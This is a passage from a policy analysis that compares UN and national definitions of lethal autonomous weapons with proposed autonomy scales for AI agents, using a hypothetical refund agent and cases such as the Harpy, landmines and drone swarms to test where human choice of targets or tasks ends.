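Türkiye spoke next and said it would join the consensus provided that the text created no new legal obligations and left open the nature of any future agreement. It understood paragraph 25 as purely descriptive. It also said that references to control and human judgment elsewhere in the report should not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, a weapon could perform autonomous functions, such as protecting itself, within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. Dozens of other states wanted the group's work to be a step towards a binding treaty, and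 Türkiye repeated that it should not be.

### Narrower and broader definitions

Paragraph 25 is far wider than some governments' earlier positions. In 2018 China gave the group five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. It had to carry a lethal payload, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill and maim regardless of conditions or targets, and learn from its surroundings in ways that exceeded human expectations. Few, if any, armed forces would want such a weapon. That same year China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but under this description the ban would not have required it to give up any weapon it wanted.

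The United Kingdom excluded existing weapons in a different way. Its 2017 military doctrine on drones defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and then choosing its own course of action to bring about a desired result. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that this definition was inconsistent with those of other governments, and Britain has since dropped it.

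The ICRC has long used one of the broadest definitions, under which an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, its sensors trigger the strike when they detect something that matches a general target profile. The weapon doesn't have to be sophisticated or use AI.

Two old weapons show how far apart these definitions are. The Harpy is a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries. Its crew launches it from a truck towards an area where they expect enemy radars. It can circle for more than two hours, comparing any radar signals it detects with a stored library. When it finds a match, it dives at the transmitter and explodes. The crew chooses the area and the types of radar, but need not know which radar the Harpy will hit or even whether one is there. An ordinary anti-personnel landmine simply explodes when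 something presses on it hard enough.

| Definition | Harpy | Landmine |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | Out: it attacks only radars and does not learn | Out, but only because it does not learn |
| United Kingdom, 2017 | Out: it understands no intent | Out: it understands no intent |
| ICRC | In | In: a very simple autonomous weapon |
| Paragraph 25, 2026 | In, unless people picked out the particular radar | Doubtful: a pressure plate may not "identify" anything |

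A landmine comes closer than the Harpy to meeting China's 2018 description, though China surely didn't intend that. Most mines can kill, need no operator, can't easily be deactivated once laid, and will explode whether a soldier or a child steps on them. China chose characteristics that make a weapon frightening rather than ones that show who selects the target.

The landmine is also the hardest case for paragraph 25. No one has determined its specific target, so the exception in sub-paragraph A doesn't exclude it, but it may not identify and select a target at all. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (2025) counts anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines among existing autonomous weapons. But a pressure plate doesn't distinguish a soldier from a cow, so one could reasonably say that it identifies nothing. The mine would then fall outside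 the characterisation because it is cruder than other weapons, which is close to what Norway feared from the wording "positively identify". There would be a much stronger case for including a mine that used sensors to recognise a tank's sound or vibrations. The question matters little in practice, because the CCW already has a protocol on mines and a separate treaty bans anti-personnel mines for the states that have joined it.

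The Harpy shows why the dispute over design mattered. Israel Aerospace Industries designed it to destroy radars, and China bought some in the 1990s. In August 2026 China proposed saying that autonomous weapons "are designed to be used to kill people". The Harpy can kill people operating a radar, but under China's wording its maker could have argued that it was outside the characterisation.

In 2017, Britain's old definition excluded every weapon in service, but it would fit many of today's civilian AI agents fairly well. Somebody who tells an agent to "sort out the billing system" is giving it higher-level intent and leaving it to work out the steps.

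### Two more years of drafting

The group recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, endorse the group's work and decide what to do next. In den Bosch reported this to the preparatory meeting, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Supporters of a treaty hoped for a mandate to negotiate one. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the group's report didn't reflect all the progress states had made, but judged it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

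The conference ended on November 21 without granting that mandate. Instead, it instructed the GGE to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, according to the legal news site Jurist. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but that wasn't enough under the consensus rule. The coalition called the result a diluted mandate, and the ICRC said it regretted the outcome. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward".

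One criticism of the September text is that states could agree on it only because each was free to read it differently. Sari argues that paragraph 25 leaves important questions open and that they will probably return in any negotiations. Norway's delegate made a similar point during the drafting, saying that the relationship between the two sentences of sub-paragraph A was not entirely clear, but that this was "constructive ambiguity" that later work could resolve. Türkiye accepted the same words as governments that wanted much stricter human control, which is further evidence for the criticism.

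In den Bosch defended the text by saying that the group should not make "better the enemy of good". Pakistan added that none of the convention's arms control agreements had started from a perfect description of its subject. According to the United Nations transcript, Switzerland's delegate said on September 3 that the text fell short of what the Swiss wanted, but that it was a "possible landing zone" given how far apart the governments were, and already the minimum needed to move forward.

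The defence is convincing about the main sentence. The group heard both sides on whether to classify a weapon by its abilities or by its designers' purpose, and it chose abilities rather than hide the disagreement behind vague wording. The chair put the choice on the record. This is an achievement after twelve years, especially since China had begun with a description that hardly any weapon could meet.

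The critics have a better case on sub-paragraph A. The exception for specific targets decides many of the difficult cases, and its meaning depends heavily on a statement that In den Bosch read aloud on the last day. Norway argued that states can easily narrow a broad description later but will struggle to widen a narrow one. This also counts against leaving the exception unclear, because a government that benefits from a generous reading will have little reason to give it up.

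The ambiguity matters little for now, because no legal duty depends on paragraph 25. That could change by the end of 2028. Leaving the legal form until last makes the drafting harder, because a government that expects a voluntary framework can accept a broad characterisation, but the same words in a binding protocol might cover weapons it already owns.

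## Autonomy scales proposed for AI agents

Developers of civilian agents have never had to agree on one definition of autonomy, so researchers, companies and standards bodies have each proposed their own. Most are scales with three to seven levels, and several borrow from the motor industry's levels of driving automation. Some cover a single profession. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has three levels for medical agents, and *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) has six for agents that work with data.

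The scales measure different things, though their numbers look interchangeable. Depending on the scale, a high number can mean that the user has little to do, that the agent is very capable, that the model controls the program, or that an organisation has decided to give the agent a lot of freedom. The same agent can therefore be correctly rated near the top of one scale and near the bottom of another.

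### Feng's five user roles

Feng and colleagues measure autonomy by the role an agent's design leaves for its user. To separate autonomy from ability, they imagine an agent whose model, tools and request stay the same while the way it works with its user changes. The request is to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. The example products are as they stood in June 2025.

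| Level and user's role | How the research gets done | Control the user must have | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | Planning, and the choice to invoke or approve each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2, collaborator | They edit a plan together and split the tasks | Taking over the agent's work at any point | OpenAI Operator |
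| L3, consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks for advice on sources and direction | Detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no | Gemini Deep Research |
| L4, approver | The agent asks only for passwords, say, or for a sign-off on the report's format | Approval of consequential actions, and a say in which ones need it | Devin, Manus |
| L5, observer | The agent delivers a finished report | An emergency off-switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

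At L2 the user is a collaborator who can edit the agent's work directly, while at L3 the user is a consultant who can only ask the agent to change it. An L3 agent writing a report might ask what the user wants from it. An L4 agent chooses a bullet-point format and asks the user to confirm it. At L5 the user can read the activity logs but can't steer the agent.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers should treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, rather than as an inevitable result of better models. They think the risks of L5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, except possibly in sealed test environments and in work so complex that a user's involvement would make the result worse.

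The definition has a large loophole because the "user" is whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. If a second AI agent sent the refund agent its work and approved its payments, the refund agent would have an approver and could be L4, even if no person saw any of the payments. This definition makes sense for agents that work in teams, but a regulator who wanted to know about human control would have to add the word "human".

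Feng and colleagues propose using the levels mainly for autonomy certificates. A developer would send an outside body a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company. It would run its own private tests and, if the results supported the case, issue a certificate that holds only for a given model, set of tools and environment. A new tool or environment would require a renewal, though a minor update might be processed faster.

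The certificates are still a proposal, but developers who combine agents could use them to choose a workable mix. If every agent in a team were L1, they would all wait for instructions, and a team of only L5 agents would be hard to steer or audit. Testers could also focus on long-term planning in L4 and L5 agents, and on how L2 and L3 agents decide when to ask for feedback.

The proposed test, which adds human help round by round until the agent succeeds, does not match the definition well. An agent is rated L5 only if it succeeds in the first round, without any help. A poor agent built never to consult anybody is L5 by design, but it would fail the first round and so would not be rated L5. A certificate should surely warn people about an incompetent agent that runs unattended.

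### Scales based on ability, code or permission

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines autonomy as the capacity to act without outside direction or control. It adapts the levels of driving automation into six grades. An A.0 system can do only what its principal (the person or people it works for) dictates. An A.1 system can do one task by itself, and an A.2 system can do a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over. An A.3 system does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input on critical decisions. An A.4 system can do everything alone in certain circumstances, and an A.5 system needs no oversight.

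Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't think autonomy is enough by itself, so they add three more ratings. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity runs from pursuing one simple aim to breaking a large aim into many subgoals and balancing them. Generality is the range of different tasks the system can handle. The four ratings form an "agentic profile". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drew up four such profiles, for systems that are now old.

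| Rating (0 to 5) | AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Efficacy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Goal complexity | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Generality | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy rating, although AlphaGo could only play moves on a simulated board and Claude could operate a web browser. The other three ratings show this difference, which is the best argument for using a profile of all four ratings instead of a single number. The Pentagon similarly considers a weapon's autonomy together with what it will hit and how much harm it can do.

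The efficacy rating comes from a grid with three kinds of environment, which leaves out some actions that matter for agents. In a simulated environment, nothing real happens. In a "mediated" one, a person must turn the system's output into a real effect, and in a "physical" one, the system handles tangible objects. A payment that software issues by itself fits none of these. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treated Claude's environment as mainly mediated, while noting that Claude could sometimes act more directly through other software.

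They also suggest that an A.1 system may need only periodic review, while an A.4 system may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. They consider A.5 undesirable unless a system's effects are wholly contained, its aims are reliably aligned with people's, and its capabilities are limited. They don't say who should assign the ratings. Some grades also mix ability with supervision. Whether a principal "must remain engaged", as A.2 requires, depends as much on the people around the system as on what the system can do.

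*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, defines five levels of autonomy by how much the model determines what a program does. At the lowest level, the program only prints what the model writes. At the second, the model chooses between two paths that a programmer wrote, and at the third, it chooses a tool and the inputs for it. At the fourth, a "multi-step agent" also decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the fifth, a "fully autonomous agent" writes new code and runs it.

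"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that nobody should build agents at the highest of its five levels, because risks to people grow as users give up control. It is unclear how many systems this would rule out. The paper's table defines the top level as any model that creates and executes new code, which many ordinary coding agents do routinely. Elsewhere the paper adds "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude from that level an agent whose code runs only in a sealed-off environment.

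Google DeepMind published an earlier autonomy table in Morris and colleagues' *Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper mainly about measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence. The table's levels describe the AI's role: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. Feng's scale also uses "consultant" and "collaborator", but it applies them to the user and puts them in the opposite order. Greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, though Morris and colleagues say that people may still prefer a lower one. The table is now mostly of historical interest because it uses "agent" for a final stage that still seemed distant in 2023.

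The team at ExxonMobil that wrote *Separating Capability from Permission* gives each agent two ratings. The first, from C1 to C5, is for what the agent can do. The second, from A1 to A5, is for what the company allows it to do:

- A1, "hands on": a person calls the agent for one small task at a time.
- A2, "instructions on": the agent gives advice, and people carry it out.
- A3, "eyes on": the agent acts under supervision. Its actions need approval, or must be reversible, or must come with some other safeguard.
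- A4, "mind on": people set goals and limits in advance and don't oversee individual steps.
- A5, "mind off": people set policies, and the agent runs operations within them.

Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which limits how high a level they can choose. They then consider the possible harm, whether people could reverse it and who would be accountable. If the risk is unacceptable, they choose a lower level, and if it is unacceptable even at A1, the company shouldn't deploy the agent without redesigning it. A coding agent that saves changes under version control could be A3, because someone can restore the earlier version. That reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant. The team expects most applications to stay between A1 and A3.

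This is the only one of these scales on which rating an agent means deciding what it may do. It assigns that decision to the company's own risk reviewers, which is a weakness because they work for the organisation that wants to use the agent. Its "A3" is unrelated to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "A.3".

### What the AI companies use

Anthropic came closest to using a scale of its own in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and with the service through which other developers use its models. Claude rated individual tool calls, which are single requests by the model to use a tool, on separate scales of 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Each score therefore describes one action, and a product's rating is only an average over many actions.

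That avoids a problem with most of the other scales, since an agent that works closely with its user in the morning and alone in the afternoon doesn't need one label for the whole day. But the scale is a research instrument, and its scores have no practical consequences. An AI model assigns them from the records available to it, which may not show that a person later checks the result in another program.

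OpenAI and Google do not appear to have adopted an official autonomy scale for agents. OpenAI's 2023 paper on governing agents treated "agenticness" as a matter of degree with several components, but did not divide it into levels. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI tracked its progress internally in five stages: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. These stages describe what AI can do but do not specify how freely a particular agent may act.

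### Standards bodies and governments

ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard for AI terminology, defines a scale of seven levels: no automation, assistance, partial automation, conditional automation, high automation, full automation and autonomy. At full automation, a system can perform its entire mission without outside intervention. The standard calls a system autonomous only at the seventh level, where it can change its own goals or its intended domain of use without oversight.

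By this standard the Harpy is not autonomous, because it can't decide to hunt anything other than radars. The threshold is about as high as the one in Britain's abandoned 2017 military definition, and it similarly excludes almost every system in use. The standard only defines terms. It doesn't appoint anyone to rate systems, and its levels impose no duties.

In February 2026, the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published a framework that ranks agents like employees. An "intern" agent may observe and report, a "junior" one recommends actions for a person to approve, a "senior" one acts and notifies people, and a "principal" one works alone within its field. An agent's rank can rise based on its record, and people can lower it. The organisation that runs the agent assigns the rank, which determines what the agent may do, as with ExxonMobil's permission levels. The framework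 is not a formal standard.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, treats autonomy as one of several things that affect risk, along with an agent's tools and whether people can reverse its actions. It has no numbered scale but describes a range of arrangements much like Feng's: the agent proposes and a human operates, the two collaborate, the agent operates and a human approves, or the agent operates and a human observes. The framework is voluntary, so none of these arrangements triggers a legal duty.

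The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. Its work has focused on security, how agents identify themselves and how they work together, and it does not appear to have adopted an autonomy scale for AI agents. Two decades earlier, NIST had worked on a scale for uncrewed vehicles. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) cites that guidance, which rated autonomy by factors including the complexity of the mission and the difficulty of the environment. Under that guidance, a system was fully autonomous if people expected it to accomplish its mission "within a defined scope" without human intervention.

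The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but it provides no scale for those levels. A recital explains only that such systems have some independence from human involvement. The phrase helps to separate AI from software that people operate entirely by hand. The Act mainly sorts AI systems by use, such as hiring or policing, and greater autonomy doesn't move a system into a stricter category.

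### The refund agent on six scales

The table shows ratings for the refund agent in three situations: with the permission prompt on, with the prompt off while the clerk watches the screen, and with the prompt off after the clerk has gone home. Each rating is the best fit, and several are debatable. The last row uses Liu and colleagues' scoring sheet, not the Feng levels that they also adopt.

| Scale | Prompt on | Prompt off, clerk watching | Prompt off, clerk at home |
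|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L4, perhaps L1 | L5, roughly | L5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (autonomy only) | A.3 | A.4 | A.4, perhaps A.5 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Multi-step agent | Multi-step agent | Multi-step agent |
| *Separating Capability from Permission* (what the agent may do) | A3 | A3 | A4 |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Partial automation | Conditional automation | Full automation |
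| Liu and colleagues' scoring sheet | Low | Medium | High |

With the approval prompt on, the refund agent is at the second-highest of Feng's levels, because it does all the work and the clerk only approves. It scores low on Liu and colleagues' scoring sheet, at least if only payments count as actions, because a person must approve every payment. Both ratings are reasonable, since Feng's levels depend on how much of the work the user does, while the scoring sheet depends on whether the agent can act without a person's consent. The scoring sheet would be more useful to an auditor who wanted to know who controls the money.

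An L1 rating is possible because Feng's table lists approval before actions as a control for L1 and approval of consequential actions as a control for L4. These two controls are hard to tell apart when an agent has only one kind of consequential action. L4 fits better here because an L1 user also does the planning, and the clerk does none.

L5 fits only roughly when the prompt is off. An L5 user can only shut the agent down, while the clerk can cancel one payment and let the rest go through. Feng's scale has no level for this arrangement, which is common for both payments and weapons.

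The prompt and the clerk don't affect the rating on Mitchell's scale, because they don't change how the model controls the program. The retailer therefore can't lower the rating by adding a token approver. But it could lower the rating by having ordinary code feed complaints to the model one at a time and stop when the inbox is empty. The refund agent would drop a level because the model would no longer decide whether to continue, even though the same customers would get the same refunds.

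The last column separates scales that describe a design from those that describe a working arrangement. When the clerk goes home, the rating changes on the last three scales but stays at L5 on Feng's, which depends on how developers designed the agent. The Pentagon's operator-supervised category has the same weakness, because it also stays the same when the clerk leaves. ExxonMobil's reviewers might equally refuse to let the refund agent run at A4, and the retailer would then have to switch it off at weekends.

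None of the six ratings would change if the largest possible refund rose from $20 to $20,000. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy rating might reflect the increase, and ExxonMobil's reviewers would consider the increase before choosing a level.

### Rating real products

The AI Agent Index is the largest published attempt to apply one of these scales. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), was a public database of 67 deployed agents. The second, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers only 30 agents but records 45 pieces of information about each, including its level on Feng's scale. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept widely used, general-purpose products that were available by the end of 2025.

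| Type of agent | Number | Levels found |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | Mostly L1 to L3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4 to L5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | L1 to L2 while a customer designs them, often L3 to L5 once running |

Most of the 30 agents operate across a range of levels. ChatGPT Agent covers L2 to L4. Claude Code covers L1 to L4 because it resembles a simple chatbot in planning mode but can take many steps without asking when automatic approval is on. HubSpot's Breeze agents are at L1 to L3 during design and L5 when events such as a database change trigger them. *ASTELD* (2026), which classifies agent platforms on six axes, likewise lists the personal assistant OpenClaw as both L2 and L4.

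These ratings describe what a product can be set up to do more than how people use it. For platforms on which customers build agents, Staufer and colleagues rated the most capable agent that someone could readily set up. They relied on documents, demonstrations and the products' interfaces, and did not run experiments. Companies had four weeks to correct the 30 entries but commented substantively on only four.

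The Index also shows that the numbers mean little outside their own scale. To be included, an agent needed at least "intermediate autonomy" on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. This is A.3, the fourth of their six grades, and Staufer and colleagues matched it to L2, the second of Feng's five levels.

The entries were checked, but not in a way that really tests whether raters agree on levels. Seven experts filled in the database, each responsible for certain kinds of information, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. They found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 entries, just under 3%, and settled them by discussion. That figure includes entries that are easy to agree on, such as prices and release dates. Reviewing a colleague's answer is also a weaker check than choosing a level without having seen it, and wide ranges such as L1 to L4 make disagreement less likely.

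Cihon and colleagues measured how closely researchers agreed when scoring an agent's autonomy from its code. They read the code instead of running the agent, which can be expensive or risky. Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. They rated each application as lower, middle or higher autonomy on five attributes, then agreed on a final score.

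| Attribute | What earns the "higher" score | Lower / middle / higher | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent can run arbitrary code | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Access to the internet and the host computer | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | No limit on exchanges between agents | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | The agents never consult the user | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 |
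| Observability | No logs | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 |

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is (P − C) / (1 − C), where P is the share of pairs of ratings that match and C is the share expected to match by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa across all five attributes was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial.

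The low kappa for actions probably overstates how much the raters disagreed. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when nearly every application gets the same score. If the raters' individual scores were distributed like the final ones, the raters would have agreed about 78% of the time on actions (kappa 0.30) and about 80% on orchestration (kappa 0.67). With only ten applications, a few disagreements also change these figures a lot.

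The number reflects a real difficulty, though. Developers can give an agent extra abilities through custom tools or a second framework, and a reader of the code has to find them. To judge human involvement, the researchers mostly needed to check one setting, which tells an AutoGen agent to ask for human input always, never, or only when deciding whether to stop.

Even the score for human involvement can mislead. Two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each have one sub-agent that involves a person and others that work without one. Dream Team nevertheless got the "higher" autonomy score and GraphRAG the "lower" one, possibly because the person is only a fallback in Dream Team but the main source of input in GraphRAG. Cihon and colleagues also wondered how to compare an agent that asks for approval after trying several search tools with one that asks after every mouse click. They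 suggested that the answer might depend on which actions need approval, which their scale didn't record.

Their results suggest that people can agree fairly well on a level when they score each attribute separately and look for something specific in the code. Nobody appears to have shown the same for Feng's five levels or Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades, and regulators would need to know whether people can agree on those before attaching duties to them.

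### The military's objection to numbered levels

The Defense Science Board's 2012 task force advised the Pentagon against numbered levels of autonomy. It thought the Pentagon was using too little autonomy, partly because of poor design, so its advice did not come from caution about autonomy.

Its co-chairs objected that a single level can't describe a whole mission. They also argued that levels draw attention to the computer rather than to how it and its operator work together to get a result, and that levels wrongly imply that machine intelligence comes in distinct steps.

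The task force recommended that designers explicitly assign mental tasks to either the person or the computer, instead of using levels of autonomy. The division could vary with the rank of the people involved, since a pilot and a commander need different things from the same aircraft. Designers would also state what they gave up with each choice.

For the refund agent, this would mean listing who does what: software reads the complaint and finds the order, the clerk decides on unusual refunds, a manager sets the spending limit, and a specific person is responsible for mistakes made at the weekend. A developer could build from that list far more easily than from the label "L4".

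The AI Agent Index supports much of the objection. If Claude Code is anywhere from L1 to L4, an engineer can learn almost nothing from its level about how to design it, and a regulator can learn little about what it will do on a given day.

The best reply is that the task force was judging levels as a design tool, and levels can have other uses. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to adopt clear levels widely because they would help people understand what a system can do and what risks it carries. They blame the lack of such distinctions for much of the confusion about what an agent is. Someone choosing a product won't read a list of who does which task, but may well remember that one kind of agent asks before spending money and another doesn't.

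This reply is persuasive only if the label describes what the agent is doing now. Staufer and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Agent uses one interface for everything from answering questions to acting on the web, so users may not expect a particular request to have real consequences. A notice that appeared when the agent moved from answering to acting could warn them, but printing "L2 to L4" on the product would not. In the refund agent's case, an on-screen message saying "payments go out unless you cancel them" would probably help the clerk more than any of the ratings in the table.

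## Who chooses the target or the task

The Pentagon's directive and the UN characterisation make nearly the same main distinction. If a person has picked out a particular target or a discrete group of targets, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the directive and outside the UN characterisation. If people have only described a category, and the weapon finds members of it to attack, both texts generally treat it as autonomous. In den Bosch's closing statement to the UN group comes close to reducing this distinction to who determined which objects belong to the target group. According to the United Nations transcript, the exception applies only if the attackers "have themselves determined" the grouping.

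People select something in every attack, so the question of who chooses the target has to be about particular objects. In *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016), Heather Roff, a researcher who compiled a database of 284 weapon systems, objected that the word "select" in the American definition is unclear, asking "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) shows how many steps the word can cover. Under NATO doctrine, staff put possible targets on a candidate list, check the intelligence, confirm that each target is lawful and rank the approved ones. The crew must then positively identify the target before firing.

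People play some part in choosing targets for every weapon. Even the Harpy's crew selects a category of target, enemy radars. Sari concludes that the UN group's line depends on who determined the specific object of attack, not on who chose its category.

One way to apply the line is to imagine that another object of the same kind appears after launch. A Harpy that destroys a radar its crew never knew about has worked as intended, but a missile fired at one tank has hit the wrong target if it strikes another that has just driven into view. The two weapons may be equally bad at telling objects apart, but only the missile's crew chose a particular object to attack.

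### Homing munitions

Weapons that steer themselves to a target are older than the debate about autonomy. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews fired it only at ships they had already found, and the microphones corrected their aim.

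A modern air-to-air missile can work in much the same way. The pilot may be too far away to see the enemy aircraft and must rely on radar, altitude, speed and electronic identification signals. If the missile locks on only after launch, it carries no data about the particular aircraft the pilot has chosen and may hit a different one, so the pilot has to aim and time the shot to keep other aircraft out of the missile's view. Scharre has compared such weapons to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect" (quoted in Lipton, 2023, *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms*).

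The line therefore classifies homing munitions, but an inspector can't apply it by examining the hardware. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes a pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead and fires a missile that then finds and destroys a radar without any supervision. The Harpy's last few steps are almost identical. The two cases differ in what the crew knew before launch, and in how widely and how long the weapon searches.

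Sari notes that if the crew widens the release settings to let the missile attack any member of a class within a search area, the missile starts to resemble the Harpy. The crew couldn't keep the semi-autonomous label by calling "any radar in this valley" a target group, since both texts exclude general classes. They could more easily exploit the Department of Defense definition's reliance on tactics that "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in view, because it sets no minimum probability. A crew with poor intelligence could maximize that probability and still have an even chance of hitting something else. A limit on the search area and search time would be harder to exploit than a test based on a pilot's account of what he expected to find.

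### Operation Spiderweb

In Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, operators selected "target groups" on their screens, according to Just Security. If an operator marked a particular row of parked bombers, a person chose the targets, even if the drones' software ranked them.

If the operator's choice amounted to "bombers on this airfield", the software was choosing within a category, although a small one. Just Security's wording fits the first reading better but doesn't rule out the second. The two descriptions might have covered the same aircraft, since parked bombers stay where they are. They would cover different aircraft only if another bomber landed after the signal dropped. Only a drone with the wider instruction should attack that bomber. Widening the description would therefore move the drone into the autonomous category, even if every bomb fell in the same place that day.

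### The formation that scatters

Just Security describes a harder, hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to look for cover. According to Just Security, it is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment, even within a bounded area.

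In den Bosch's question gives a clearer answer than that. The commander determined which tanks belonged to the group when approving the attack, and a tank still belongs to it after driving away from the others. If the drones have tracked each tank throughout, they are still attacking what a person chose. If they have lost the tanks and are searching for anything of the same model, they are choosing within a category. Scharre and Horowitz thought future weapons might recognise one particular tank by a unique signature, which would let a drone find it again, but a drone that can recognise only the model can't do this.

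Awkwardly, the swarm can change category in mid-flight with the same software and the same orders. The directive might help, because it requires a weapon to stop or get more input from an operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. Sari also cites Norway's military manual, which requires attackers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him. A similar rule for groups would require somebody to choose again once the drones lose track of the tanks. With the radio jammed, that would often mean calling off the attack, so armed forces would have reason to resist the rule.

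A commander might try to avoid the problem by approving an attack on all the tanks of an enemy brigade. A brigade is arguably a discrete group, because every tank either belongs to it or doesn't, so the word "discrete" would not be enough by itself to exclude this wider description. But the description fails under In den Bosch's reading, because only the enemy has the list of tanks and nobody on the attacking side has determined which ones are on it.

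### The refund agent under three instructions

Suppose the retailer turns the permission prompt off and gives the refund agent one of three instructions.

If a manager tells an agent to refund 12 customers and supplies their account numbers, a person has chosen everyone who will be paid, even if the agent runs overnight with nobody watching. Turning off the approval prompt makes the refund agent autonomous in the Pentagon's sense only if the agent also chooses whom to pay.

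If a retailer's manager tells an agent to "refund everyone hit by the outage on March 3," who determines the group depends on whether anyone has already listed the affected accounts. People have determined it if technical staff have a log of 340 affected accounts and the manager tells the agent to refund those. If the agent has to read the complaints and work out who was affected, the agent determines the group. The second case is close to a definition of identification that the UN group considered in September 2025 and later dropped, under which a system scans its environment and matches what it finds against a set profile. More people can still claim they were affected, even though the outage is over and the number who actually were is fixed.

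An agent told to "refund whoever deserves it" chooses the customers and also decides what counts as deserving. Weapons seldom have that much freedom. According to Sari, most people in the field assume that autonomous weapons match objects to a profile their operators supplied, rather than defining their own sets of targets.

The distinction used to define autonomous weapons groups an agent that judges who was affected by an outage with one that judges who deserves money, although the second has far more discretion. A company that adopted this distinction would do better with three grades, based on whether the agent is given a fixed list, applies a fixed criterion, or must work out the criterion itself.

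A retailer could also try to satisfy the test by having the agent compile a list of 40,000 names for a manager to sign. Sari describes a similar worry in the UN talks, that a person who rubber-stamps a machine's proposals could take a weapon outside the definition. He proposes treating identification as part of selection and asking which parts of the process people did and which they left to the machine. On that approach, the agent did nearly all the choosing, even though the manager signed the list. This seems right, but it replaces a yes-or-no answer with a matter of degree, and an auditor would need to know how the list was made.

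### Complaints that arrive after approval

In a harder version, the manager goes through 340 complaints about the outage on Friday and approves refunds for all of them as a batch. Over the weekend, another 60 customers complain about the same outage. The agent adds them to the batch and pays all 400 on Monday.

A person chose 340 of those customers and the agent chose the other 60, or 15% of the total. The manager's approval of "the outage batch" would cover the new complaints only if the manager had approved a rule for filling the batch, and such a rule describes a category of customers. The 60 are comparable to the bomber that lands after the drone has lost contact, because their complaints arrived after the manager's approval.

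This is easier to fix in software than on a battlefield, because military targets can move and hide but account numbers stay the same. The harness can save the list at the moment of approval, block payments to anyone who isn't on it, and hold later complaints for another decision. An auditor can then compare the payments with the saved list. If a manager approves a batch before any complaints have arrived, the saved list will be empty and the agent won't be able to pay anyone.

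The manager has to approve the right details, though. If the list contains only names, the agent could still decide how much each customer gets. Approving the account, the amount and the reason would leave the agent much less to decide.

### What the user's role leaves out

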